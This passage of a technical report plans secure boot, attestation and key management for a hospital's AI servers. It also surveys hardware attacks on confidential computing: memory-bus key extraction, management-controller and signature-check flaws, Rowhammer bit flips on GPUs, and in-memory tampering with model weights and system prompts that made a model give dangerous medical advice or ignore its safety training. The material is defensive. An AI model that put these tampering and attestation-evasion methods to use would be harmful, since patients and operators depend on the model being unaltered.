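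### Algorithms that age

A key can become unsafe even if nobody steals it. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate an RSA private key from the public key and sign malicious firmware with it. Nobody has announced such a computer, but boot ROM code can't be changed, so a server whose ROM supports only RSA will depend on RSA for its whole life. Microsoft's recent replacement certificates, from 2023, also use RSA, so they don't remove this risk.

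The NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), announced in 2022, sets a timetable for moving US national security systems to new algorithms. Firmware signing is one of the first uses to change. Makers were to support and prefer the new algorithms for it by 2025, and systems must use them exclusively by 2030. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for these systems generally have to comply. The rules don't apply to a hospital, but large server makers also sell to the US government, so the hospital can ask for the same features.

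The suite accepts three signature schemes for firmware: LMS, XMSS and ML-DSA. The first two use only hash functions, which cryptographers understand well, while ML-DSA relies on a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). They also take more space than RSA:

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Number of signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3,072 bits | 384 bytes | 384 bytes | No practical limit |
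| LMS, small version | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | 1,024 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | No practical limit |

An LMS key consists of many one-time keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge a signature. The signer must therefore keep a reliable count of the one-time keys it has used, even after restoring a backup. A maker that signs 21 firmware items every month would use 252 signatures a year and exhaust an LMS key with 1,024 signatures in about four years. A larger key with 32,768 signatures would last 130 years and add only 160 bytes to each signature.

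Ordinary computers made progress against RSA in 2026 too. PostQuantum.com reported in September that researchers using Anthropic's Claude had factored RSA-896, a challenge number with 896 bits, 16 days after the 862-bit RSA-260. Factoring the number in an RSA public key reveals the private key, so the result raises the question of how close firmware keys are. For the number field sieve, the best published general method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers before these results, the work to factor *N* grows roughly as

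exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

This gives an approximate comparison with RSA-896:

| RSA key | Times as much work as 896 bits |
|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 30 |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion |
| 3,072 bits | 130 million billion |

A 1,024-bit key is now a poor choice for any use, and the hospital should check for one in old management controllers and network cards. This method is still far from being able to break the 2,048-bit and 3,072-bit keys common in newer firmware. The estimate wouldn't hold if someone found a fundamentally faster algorithm, and it doesn't cover when a quantum computer might be able to break these keys.

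Newer algorithms can also fail. In July, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with a researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard. HAWK isn't part of CNSA 2.0. The attack isn't evidence that ML-DSA is broken, because ML-DSA also uses lattices but relies on a different problem. It is still a reason to prefer a server that can check two signatures of different types, or a boot ROM that already supports a second algorithm.

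### A calendar for the 200 servers

The hospital should start with an inventory. For every host, virtual machine and network card with its own key store, it should list the platform key, the key-exchange keys, the allowed certificates with their expiry dates, and the version of the forbidden list. It should also record the shim version, the SBAT minimums, the firmware version and the date the maker's support ends. On Linux, `mokutil --kek` and `mokutil --db` list most of the certificates.

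| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| This month | Finish the inventory, add missing 2023 certificates and look for test keys and 1,024-bit RSA keys |
| Every month | Compare each forbidden list with the latest release and read the security notices from all suppliers |
| Every quarter | Install boot-level updates and start one server from its recovery disk |
| Every year | List the certificates and support contracts that end within two years, and order replacements for hardware that will lose support |
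| Every two years | Rotate the hospital's own signing keys |
| Next server purchase | Ask for boot ROMs that support post-quantum signatures |
| June 2033 | Start replacing the Windows UEFI CA 2023, which expires on June 13, 2035, on machines that run Windows |
| June 2036 | Start replacing the Microsoft UEFI CA 2023, which expires on June 13, 2038 |

An urgent revocation shouldn't wait for the quarterly update. The hospital should also rotate a key early if it may have leaked or if someone who could use it leaves. To rotate a key safely, staff add the new certificate to all 200 servers and confirm that each one accepts it before they start signing with the new key. They remove the old certificate last.

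Red Hat recommends testing a certificate update before installing it on all machines of the same model and firmware version. The hospital could choose four pilot servers, or more if it needs them to cover every combination in its inventory. On these, staff would:

1. Install the maker's latest firmware.
2. Add the 2023 key-exchange key and then the new allowed certificates, keeping the 2011 ones for now. They should prepare the verifier and any disk-unlocking keys first, because this changes the server's measurements.
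3. Install the current shim and GRUB, and restart.
4. Rebuild the recovery disks and check that the server starts from them.
5. Install the new forbidden list, restart, and confirm that the server refuses a program on it.
6. Reset one server's firmware to its defaults and check that it still starts and still has the new certificates.

Removing the 2011 third-party certificate would block every old shim at once, including those nobody has found yet. But it would also block Ubuntu 26.04's original installation disk and any option ROM that has only the old signature. Reversing the change could be difficult. fwupd's *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates* warns that a machine with only the new key-exchange key can't load the expired certificate again. The hospital should try the removal on one pilot server after it has replaced all its boot programs and recovery disks.

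If the pilot servers run normally for a week, staff can update 20 more, then the remaining 176 in groups of eight. At one group a night, this last stage takes 22 nights and never takes more than 4% of the servers out of service at once. Any server that can't take the new certificates should go to the top of the replacement list. Until it is replaced, the hospital should keep it away from patient records, because its forbidden list will get further out of date.

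## Handling measurements that stop matching the approved state

Each round of updates to the 200 servers changes some of their measurements, and the verifier will reject an updated server unless the new values are on its approved list. Configuration drift occurs when a device's state or trust settings gradually depart from the approved ones. It can make a healthy server fail attestation or let a vulnerable one pass.

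### Why healthy machines fail

Updates are a common cause of mismatches. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting applications, describes experiments by Ruffin and colleagues on Keylime, an open-source system that combines TPM reports with IMA's record of the files a Linux machine has used. In those experiments, unexpected operating-system updates caused false attestation failures.

An update can also change the format of the evidence. After a firmware update in October 2025, confidential virtual machines using AMD SEV-SNP on Google Cloud began producing version 4 reports, which could break programs written to read version 3. Earlier that year, Google warned that SEV-SNP and Intel TDX machines running SLES 15 SP7 or Ubuntu 25.04 didn't support remote attestation. Customers who needed it had to use an earlier operating system release.

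Vendors sometimes release firmware before they publish its reference values. A prospective buyer of an NVIDIA H200 pointed out in the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?* that NVIDIA's service had no reference file for one of the card's firmware versions. The verifier can't approve a card running that version, even if the firmware is genuine.

The reference data can also be wrong. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* (Scott_R_Intel, 2025) reports that Intel's service had been "over-enforcing" upgrade requirements on some processors since mid-May. The service required a BIOS update when microcode (low-level processor code) loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Intel scheduled the first corrections for August 8, and customers who kept local copies of the data had to refresh them.

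Repairs change measurements too. On some GPUs in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by burning fuses. The GPU then works normally, but drivers older than 550.127.05 don't recognize the change, so they report a mismatch. NVIDIA says these mismatches aren't a security vulnerability and recommends updating the driver.

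### Why vulnerable machines pass

Intel disclosed a set of fixes for TDX, its technology for confidential virtual machines, on February 10, 2026. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, its default reference data won't include them until February 10, 2027. Until then, a verifier that uses the default data can report a server without these fixes as up to date.

Intel calls the default data "standard" and also offers "early" data at the time of disclosure. Intel says such grace periods exist because immediate enforcement could deny service to a large share of users whose machines still lack the update. Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software, warned that a cloud provider could put off security updates for 12 months without the customer being able to tell, although the customer can tell if its verifier requests the early data. Scott_R_Intel writes in *Intel® Provisioning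 Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that a verifier can also request the data for a particular round of fixes.

The hospital should use the early data and set a shorter grace period of its own. With a limit of 30 days after disclosure, it would have started rejecting servers without February's fixes on March 12, 2026. Intel suggests that policies check the machine's update status, the date attached to that status and any open security advisories. The list of advisories isn't enough by itself, because Intel's verification library had a fault that could leave some advisories out until a release in late 2025 fixed it. The fault didn't affect the update status.

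Some systems avoid false alarms by measuring less. On a Google Cloud confidential virtual machine, the first register of the virtual TPM leaves out the full firmware file so that changes unrelated to security don't disrupt attestation. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* says this is "for stability". As a result, this register can't reveal every change to the firmware, but a customer using SEV-SNP or TDX can check the firmware in the processor's own measurements.

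Staff can weaken a check by excluding too many files from it. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* describes an exclude list of paths whose files the verifier won't try to match. The list is useful for log files that change every minute. But if an administrator stops an alarm by excluding a whole folder of programs, an attacker can put an altered program there. Ruffin and colleagues found five weaknesses that let an attacker evade IMA-based detection even when the exclude list is strict.

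### Counting the states and the alarms

Suppose the hospital permits three releases of each of six components. A server can then be in any of

3⁶ = 729

approved states. If the verifier compared one digest for the whole server, staff would need 729 reference values. If it checked each component separately, they would need only 6 × 3 = 18. Permitting a fourth release of one component would add 243 combined states but only one separate value.

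A TPM register that covers several components has the same problem as a whole-server digest, so the verifier should compare the individual digests in the log. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, the company publishes expected values only for registers that stay the same across machines and configurations, so the hospital has to use the log to check the other registers anyway.

Separate checks accept all 729 combinations, including some that nobody has tested. The hospital can add rules for components that depend on each other, such as the management controller and programmable chip in NVIDIA's switch trays. It can also set a minimum version for each component. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for measuring software in the protected area of Arm processors, stores a digest and a minimum version for each component.

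Now suppose each of the 1,600 accelerators restarts once a month and 0.1% of restarts produce a false mismatch. The expected number of false alarms is

1,600 × 12 × 0.001 = 19.2 a year,

or about one every 19 days. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the hospital should replace it with its own rate after a few months. At 1%, staff would face 192 alarms a year and might start approving whatever value the server reports.

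### The H100s that failed after a reboot

On February 19, 2026, an H100 in a Google Cloud confidential virtual machine failed attestation after a reboot. It passed after a fresh start on March 1, then failed again the next day after an automatic reboot. lripoll96 reported the problem to NVIDIA in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot on GCP*. Further reboots didn't help, but fully stopping and starting the virtual machine did.

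Only measurement 9, a firmware measurement, was wrong. The report's signature, nonce and certificates were valid, and the driver and VBIOS versions matched their reference files. The wrong value was identical on both dates, which makes random corruption unlikely. lripoll96 asked what measurement 9 covers and why a reboot changes it, but the thread has no answer.

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the failure as a known issue. It confirms that the workaround is to fully stop and restart the virtual machine, and that rebooting from inside it doesn't help. It says Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix, but doesn't explain the cause.

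lripoll96 suspected that the failure occurs when the virtual machine reboots without first giving up its hardware. That would fit some setting in the GPU that survives a reboot, though nobody has confirmed it. Old firmware is another possibility. The GPU had VBIOS 96.00.CF, while NVIDIA lists 96.00.D9 as the minimum for running one H100 in confidential mode with its 580-series software. But the same GPU firmware version passed after a fresh start, so its age can't be the whole explanation.

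The hospital should approve a new value only if NVIDIA publishes it, because malicious firmware would also give the same wrong value each time, as happened here. The hospital should instead withhold patient records from the virtual machine, stop and start it once, and return it to service only if it passes attestation.

The failed report also lacked values for two claims the hospital requires, on secure boot and debugging. lripoll96 attributed this to a known NVIDIA issue. The hospital's policy should treat a missing value as a failure, since otherwise an attacker might only have to remove a claim to pass the check.

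### Replacing an approved version

The hospital can prevent many false alarms by changing the approved list before it changes the servers. For a firmware update, the procedure could be:

1. **Get the reference values.** Staff download them from the supplier and check the signature before using them. Google follows this order for its virtual machines' firmware in *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*. If no reference values exist yet, the update waits, unless it fixes an urgent flaw.
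2. **Try the new policy on old evidence.** Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes storing attestation evidence so that staff can replay it later, including for "what if" checks. If the draft policy would have rejected 30 servers last week, staff can find out why before it takes effect.
3. **Update four pilot servers.** Their new measurements should match the supplier's values after a full restart.
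4. **Accept both versions until a fixed date.** The verifier should enforce that date without anyone having to remember it.
5. **Update the other servers in groups.**
6. **Withdraw the old values.** Staff can then raise the rollback counters, once they have replaced the old recovery images.

The rollout would take 30 days, with a week for the pilots, one night for the next 20 servers and 22 nights for the rest. Accepting the old version for 45 days would leave 15 days to update servers that were broken or switched off.

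An attacker could use those 45 days to put the old firmware back on an updated server. The verifier can prevent this by no longer accepting the old version from a server as soon as that server has passed with the new one. Staff who need to go back to the old version then have to request an exception.

NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* provides only one set of values for the two switch chips in a tray, even though the chips may briefly run different firmware during an update. The hospital should keep the tray out of service during the update and check it after both chips have finished updating. A rule that always accepts chips with different firmware would hide an update that failed halfway.

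Staff also need to know when an update will appear in the attestation evidence. Some Intel fixes work as soon as the operating system loads them, but one type appears there only after a complete power-off. Until then, a server with the fix looks as if it doesn't have it.

The same procedure works for a new model version. The hospital checks the publisher's signature, tests the exact files, adds their root digest to the approved list and deploys the model to the pilot servers first. If the loader contains the approved digests, as in CORDE, the loader's reference value has to change too. To retire the old version, the hospital removes its digest from the list and tells the key service to stop releasing its key.

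Two approved models may summarize the same medication list differently, so the hospital should move a whole ward to the new model at once and record the model's digest with every answer. It should also avoid updating the firmware in the same week, so that staff have fewer possible causes to investigate if the answers change or a server fails.

### How often to check

| When the server attests | What this can catch | What it can miss |
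|---|---|---|
| At start-up | Changed firmware, start-up settings or model files | Anything that changes before the next restart |
| At intervals | Newly run programs, changed settings and revoked certificates | Attacks that stay in memory, or changes that someone reverses between checks |
| At the start of each session | A server that no longer passes when a client connects | Changes during the session |

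If servers were checked only at a monthly restart, one altered at a random time would stay in service for about 15 days on average. Hourly checks would reduce this to 30 minutes, but only for changes they can detect. When the verifier requests another report, the TPM signs the same start-up measurements again, so the new report adds little unless the server also takes measurements while it runs, for example with IMA.

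More frequent checks can also produce more alarms. If the 0.1% rate applied to every check instead of every restart, daily checks would produce 584 false alarms a year, and hourly checks about 14,000. A fault like the H100's lasts until someone fixes it, so the verifier should group repeated failures of the same measurement into one alarm.

Per-session attestation suits long sessions with sensitive data. The delay, about two seconds for a processor and GPU in OpenPcc, is hard to justify for short requests. The hospital could instead attest at every start-up and every hour, and have the patient-record system refuse any result older than an hour.

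### Keys as renewable leases

A server that passes the check should get access for a limited time, under a renewable lease like the one Microsoft proposes. For example, the hospital could grant 24-hour leases and have each server renew every six hours. If the verifier went down just before a renewal, the server would still have 18 hours left, enough for staff to repair the verifier without stopping the service.

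A lease on the key that decrypts the weights is hard to enforce. Once a server has decrypted the 140 GB of weights, it doesn't need the key again until it restarts, and a compromised server can ignore the expiry time. The hospital should therefore also lease something that another machine checks, such as the certificate a server needs to connect to the patient-record system.

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested this kind of cut-off with Keylime. When the researchers ran a script that wasn't on a server's approved list, Keylime detected it in under a second and signalled the other servers to stop accepting that server's network key. The whole process took about three seconds. The hospital could combine this with leases, so that a failed check ends access at once, and if the warning never arrives, access still ends when the lease expires.

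A server in a mobile clinic might spend days without a connection. Microsoft says disconnected devices have to verify and enforce locally, and should postpone risky operations or check again later if their hardware can't provide acceptable evidence. A TPM can help by sealing a key so that it releases the key only when its registers contain approved values. *PDRIMA* mentions a protocol by Sassu and colleagues that seals keys to predictable IMA measurements. Before an update, staff need to seal the key to the new values as well, or the server won't be able to unseal it afterwards.

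Staff can also collect evidence now and have another machine check it later. Google's tool for NVIDIA GPUs can save the evidence to a file and verify it in a separate step. The hospital could issue a nonce before the clinic leaves and check the file when it returns. This check can reveal a problem afterward, but it doesn't protect the patients treated that day. The clinic's lease should therefore end on the planned return date, or perhaps one day later. The server shouldn't rely only on its own clock to enforce the end date, because an attacker could turn the clock back.

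### Investigating a mismatch

Staff should save the report, the log and the verifier's answer before touching the server, because a restart may erase the only trace of an attack. They can then use the error to separate faults in the checking process from changes to the machine. This table adapts the advice in NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python tools:

| Error | Likely cause | What to do |
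|---|---|---|
| Timeout or failed download | Network or service fault | Restore the connection and try again |
| No reference file | Unsupported or very new version, or a wrong file path | Install an approved version or wait for the file |
| Nonce doesn't match | Software fault or replayed report | Send a new nonce; if it fails again, quarantine the server and tell NVIDIA |
| GPU certificate revoked | The issuer no longer trusts the device's certificate | Stop using the GPU and replace it |
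| Reference file's certificate revoked | The driver or VBIOS version is no longer acceptable | Change to a version that is still valid |
| Measurement doesn't match | Development mode, unsupported version, known fault or tampering | Confirm production mode and versions, then investigate |

When a measurement doesn't match, NVIDIA advises resetting the device, reloading the driver and running the check again. If the mismatch remains, the user should stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner. The hospital should first look for a notice that matches the hardware, version and measurement, such as the ones on repaired memory and measurement 9. An attacker could also alter a GPU with repaired memory, so the repair doesn't rule out tampering. An expired certificate can also cause a failure and needs its own replacement plan.

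The number of affected machines also helps identify the cause. If 20 servers receive the same update and only one fails, staff should inspect that server. If all 20 fail with the same value, the reference file is the more likely cause, although a compromised update could look the same. The earlier estimate implies 1.6 false alarms a month. If these are independent, five or more would occur in only about 2% of months, so five in one month is a good reason to look for a shared cause.

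### Exceptions and the approved baseline

Some mismatches will have a known, harmless cause that staff can't remove immediately. For example, a GPU with repaired memory might need a newer driver that the hospital hasn't finished testing. The hospital could allow an exception for that GPU, but the administrator who wants it back in service shouldn't approve it. The hospital could instead require joint approval from the head of security, who understands the risk of using the server, and the doctor responsible for the service, who understands the risk of doing without it.

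The exception should name the device, the measurement, the exact value and the reason. It might last 14 days, after which the verifier rejects the GPU again unless both people approve a new exception. A rule such as "ignore measurement 9 on all H100s" would be far too broad. The hospital shouldn't grant exceptions for revoked device certificates, debug mode or a mismatch that nobody can explain.

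A bad reference file could make all 200 servers fail attestation on a Saturday night. Each approver therefore needs a deputy, and an emergency exception could last 24 hours instead of 14 days. If the hospital has kept the previous reference file, restoring it may make the exception unnecessary.

Exceptions also shouldn't change the baseline, the approved state that the verifier compares measurements against. Some monitoring tools can learn a new baseline from whatever the machine is running. Suppose a technician replaces a network card on Saturday and an attacker alters the management controller's firmware the same day. If someone tells the tool on Monday to accept the current state, it will approve both changes, and the altered firmware will pass every later check.

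Under Microsoft's approach, approved updates come through a trusted build environment, and changes made on site show up as drift. The technician's new card should therefore trigger an alarm until someone matches it to the repair order and adds the supplier's reference values. Keylime recommends creating the approved policy in a secure environment, ideally on an encrypted computer that is permanently isolated from the internet. The hospital can then sign each new baseline and have its verifier refuse unsigned ones, so a server administrator can't approve their own changes.

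## Testing the evidence against known attacks

A server can match its approved baseline while an attacker reads its data or changes its answers. Some attacks forge the evidence or defeat the code that checks signatures. Others change the model after the server has measured it.

The hospital can sort these attacks by what the attacker needs, which shows who could carry them out, and by which statement each attack makes false.

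| Attack | What the attacker needs | Statement that becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access to one server and control of its operating system | "An approved confidential virtual machine is doing this work" |
| Management-controller flaws | A network connection to the controller | "The host enforces Secure Boot" |
| Supermicro validation flaws | Administrator rights on the controller | "The controller accepts only the maker's firmware" |
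| AMD microcode flaw | Administrator rights on the host | "The processor isolates the virtual machine from the host" |
| Eclypsium and NVIDIA's demonstration | Control of a privileged part of the server | "The model that passed the check is the one answering" |
| GPU bit flips | Permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU | "The weights and code in memory are the ones that were loaded" |

One attack can also enable another. Someone who takes over a management controller through the network may gain administrator rights on the host, the only access needed to exploit the AMD flaw.

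### Reading keys from the memory bus

*TEE.fail*, disclosed by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, attacks the processor features that protect confidential virtual machines. They placed a device called an interposer between a server's memory module and its slot, where it could record the encrypted data going past. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from secondhand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

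The interposer attack works without breaking the encryption, because server processors always encrypt the same value at the same memory address in the same way. If the value 5 at one address always becomes "c3", an observer who has seen the processor store a known 5 there will recognize the next "c3" at that address as a 5. Chuang and colleagues matched encrypted values this way while Intel's attestation software signed a report, and worked out the secret key that Intel had certified for that machine. The machine had all its updates, and Intel's service rated it "UpToDate".

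Anyone with this key can use any computer to sign a false report describing a confidential virtual machine that doesn't exist. The attacker needs the interposer only once. Locking the rack afterward doesn't help, because the stolen key works until Intel revokes it or the verifier stops accepting the machine it came from.

The false report also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own. The report passed verification while a chat program for a language model ran with no protection. The report described the GPU accurately, but it doesn't identify the virtual machine using that GPU. The virtual machine's attestation, which covers the GPU's driver, normally provides that link. Once an attacker can forge that attestation, nothing connects the GPU's report to the computer doing the work.

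Adding the virtual machine's identity to the GPU's report wouldn't solve this by itself, because an attacker with the stolen key could pass off their own computer as that virtual machine. Comparing the GPU's identifier with the hospital's register would expose an unregistered GPU, but a dishonest provider could still forward reports from registered ones.

Protecting the attestation key wouldn't be enough either. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key directly from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from malicious host software, but it doesn't hide the data on the wires between the processor and memory.

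Two similar attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use. Battering RAM's interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, while the other two attacks only observe memory traffic.

### No hardware fix yet

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and says its protection is not meant to stop this type of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigation. Both companies expect server operators to keep attackers away from the hardware. That is reasonable for a hospital with its own locked machine room, but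 a poor fit for a customer who buys confidential computing because they don't want to trust the provider, whose staff can open the racks.

Software can't repair the encryption. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the part of the processor that performs the encryption. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix "is not realistic as of 2026". It proposes that an organization vouch for the machines instead.

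The remedies so far are meant to establish where a server is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) matches the virtual machine's attestation with a second report, which a TPM signs and the cloud provider endorses. Together, the reports are intended to show that the virtual machine is in the provider's data centre and beyond an outside attacker's reach. This doesn't protect the customer from the provider.

A stricter approach is to accept only listed processors, which the hospital can do with its existing register. The verifier will then reject a key extracted from a secondhand server, because that server isn't one of the 200. The list doesn't help if the key comes from server 112, so any server that leaves the building for repair should lose its approval until the hospital has inspected it. The delivery check should also cover the memory slots on a few machines.

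### Management controllers open to the network

Physical access is often harder to get than a network connection to a management controller. NVIDIA's study of American Megatrends firmware, which reports 18 flaws and nine working exploits, shows what an attacker could do with such a connection. A weakness in the login protocol, known since 2013, let the researchers obtain a scrambled password for any valid username. The controller also took slightly longer to reject a username whose first letters were correct, so the researchers could find valid usernames by timing its replies. Another flaw exposed the whole user database, which stored the encrypted passwords alongside the keys for decrypting them.

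The researchers then used the controller's remote keyboard and screen to change the host's start-up settings, and got full command-line access to the host without a password for it. Secure Boot was off on that machine. If it had been on, they could have used the same remote screen to turn it off, unless the firmware menu had its own password. A menu password doesn't block their other method, writing directly to the settings chip.

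Measured boot can catch the second half of this attack because the host's TPM records whether Secure Boot is on. A verifier that requires Secure Boot will reject server 112 at the next start. However, stealing the controller password changes no measurement, and an attacker could keep the password for months before using it.

NVIDIA recommends putting the controllers on an isolated network, updating them quickly and monitoring their logins and configuration. It also found that the firmware lacked several standard defenses against memory errors, such as placing programs at unpredictable addresses. It advises customers to demand these defenses from suppliers.

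### Checks that accept the wrong firmware

A device can check signatures at every update and still accept altered firmware if the checking code is faulty. NVIDIA's researchers found such a flaw in Supermicro's management controllers, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. In September 2025, Binarly reported a way around the fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a second flaw of the same kind (CVE-2025-6198).

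The firmware image contained a table listing the parts for the checker to hash. An attacker with administrator rights on the controller could supply a false table that pointed to untouched copies of the original parts. The digest then matched and the signature was valid, but the controller installed the attacker's code.

Hospital staff test the device by changing one byte of an image and confirming that the device refuses it. This test catches a missing check but would not have revealed these flaws, which appear only with an image designed to exploit them. A separate component that hashes every byte of the stored firmware would produce a different digest. If that component relied on the same table, it could make the same mistake, so the hospital should ask the supplier which bytes the measurement covers.

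A flaw in AMD's processors, CVE-2024-56161, affected an even lower layer, the microcode. The processors are supposed to accept new microcode only if AMD has signed it. Google's researchers found that the signature check used an unsuitable hash function, so someone with administrator rights on the host could load microcode that AMD hadn't written. In a harmless demonstration, they made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. Google and AMD announced the flaw in February 2025.

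Malicious microcode could break the isolation that is supposed to protect a confidential virtual machine even from a hostile host administrator. Gu and colleagues point out that compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds all the sensitive data before it goes to the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration. The server in their H100 experiments used AMD EPYC 9634 processors, which belong to one of the affected generations.

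Unlike the memory-bus attacks, this flaw has a fix, which AMD released as new microcode. After a BIOS update, the processor's attestation report can show that the fix is in place. The hospital's verifier has to require that microcode version or a later one.

### A chest-pain patient told to stay home

International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's explanation of its October 2026 demonstration with NVIDIA. According to Eclypsium, a sufficiently privileged component can change the weights, adapters and system prompt in memory after verification has finished, which it calls an "integrity gap". The demonstration therefore didn't need a forged signature or a faulty check.

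*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes two tests in which researchers altered a model. In one, they changed its weights remotely and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. Each attack could take less than a minute, and users would not notice it.

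An attacker can make such a change from several places, including the server's firmware, memory controllers and management processors. Geller reports that the host is the easiest target because of its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers. A model that writes software could also be made to choose unsafe components or weaken its certificate checks, which would spread the damage to other systems.

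NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block these routes. This is reassuring only for servers with those protections turned on. For example, an administrator on the hospital's host can edit the GPU's memory when confidential-computing mode is off. When it is on, the attacker would first have to break into the confidential virtual machine or bypass its protection with something like the AMD flaw.

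Eclypsium sells monitoring for AI infrastructure, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for startups ten months before the demonstration. But two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, according to 何. The mechanism is also unsurprising, because software with full access to memory can change what is in it. Two examples don't show how reliably an attacker could steer a model on a chosen subject without spoiling its other answers.

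### One flipped bit in a weight

Some attackers can change GPU memory without special privileges. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in closely packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows so quickly that charge leaks from a neighboring row and flips bits there, even if that row belongs to another program.

GPUHammer, from the University of Toronto, was the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU. The researchers tested it in 2025 on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that a single flipped bit reduced one machine-learning model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

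Flipping one bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the remaining digits. The weight 0.5 is stored with the exponent bits 01110. If the first of these flips, they become 11110 and the weight becomes 32,768, which is 65,536 times as large. The error then spreads through every later calculation. If the last digit bit flips instead, 0.5 becomes about 0.5005, which would probably make no difference. The hospital's model has about 1.12 trillion bits of weights, so an attacker has to flip one that does damage, but each weight contains a candidate.

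The first doctor to use the model would notice a collapse to 0.1%, but subtler changes are also possible. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that used bit flips to make language models ignore their safety training.

### From a bit flip to the whole server

GPUBreach targets the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program can use. An ordinary program can gain access to all the GPU's memory by flipping a bit in the right record. The researchers then exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's driver to take over the host. The whole attack took less than 20 seconds on an RTX A6000, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

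Servers have a part called an IOMMU that limits which areas of the host's memory a GPU can reach. Two other teams demonstrated GPU attacks this year that work only when the IOMMU is off, which is the default BIOS setting according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. The hospital should turn it on, but GPUBreach works even with it on.

Lin, Yan and colleagues used control of the GPU's memory to change a single instruction in a widely used NVIDIA mathematics library. The change cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero without altering their weights, and it barely affected response time.

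Their test card had error-correcting memory (ECC) switched off. They found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default, probably because ECC can slow a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on as the main defense against Rowhammer.

GPUThor then showed that this wasn't enough. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a more intense way to hammer the memory and tested it on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, the A6000 had about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At that rate, several bits sometimes flip close together, and ECC can repair only one in each 16-byte group:

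| Flipped bits in one group | What ECC does |
|---|---|
| One | Repairs it, and the program continues |
| Two | Detects the error and stops the GPU, after a delay of about 10 milliseconds |
| Three or more | May "repair" the data to a wrong value without any warning |

Lin, Qu and colleagues exploited both the silent errors and the 10-millisecond delay to show that an ordinary program could take over a system with an A6000 even with ECC on. Even a failed attempt can stop the service. Their attacks caused one crash per hour on average. Recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker who resumed immediately after each recovery could keep the GPU out of service for up to a quarter of the time.

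The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack took over the host from each of the four cards with ECC on. The paper supports this only for the A6000. The other three cards were rented, and the provider didn't let the researchers turn ECC on. NVIDIA issued a security notice on August 21, and the researchers planned to publish their code on November 15, which would make the attack easier to copy.

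The hospital's accelerators may be less exposed. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use a different type of memory, HBM. Nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3 when Lin, Yan and colleagues wrote *GPUBreach*. But NVIDIA's notice suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected, so the hospital shouldn't treat HBM as proof of safety. An attacker also has to run a program on the GPU, which is easy for another customer on a shared card but much harder on a server that runs only the hospital's approved software.

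### Why a digest taken at loading misses these changes

If a bit flips in the loaded model an hour after the loader has checked it, the files and the digest in the attestation are still correct. A new TPM report would only repeat that digest.

A block-checked volume has the same limit, because Linux doesn't need to read the weights again while the model is running. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for detecting cheating in Linux games, states that IMA can't detect code added to a program's memory after launch.

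Detecting a change in memory requires hashing the memory again. The serving software may rearrange the weights or split them among eight accelerators, so the new digest won't necessarily match the publisher's. The hospital would need to take a reference digest from each accelerator right after loading and compare later digests with it. An attacker who knew the schedule could still restore the original bits just before each check.

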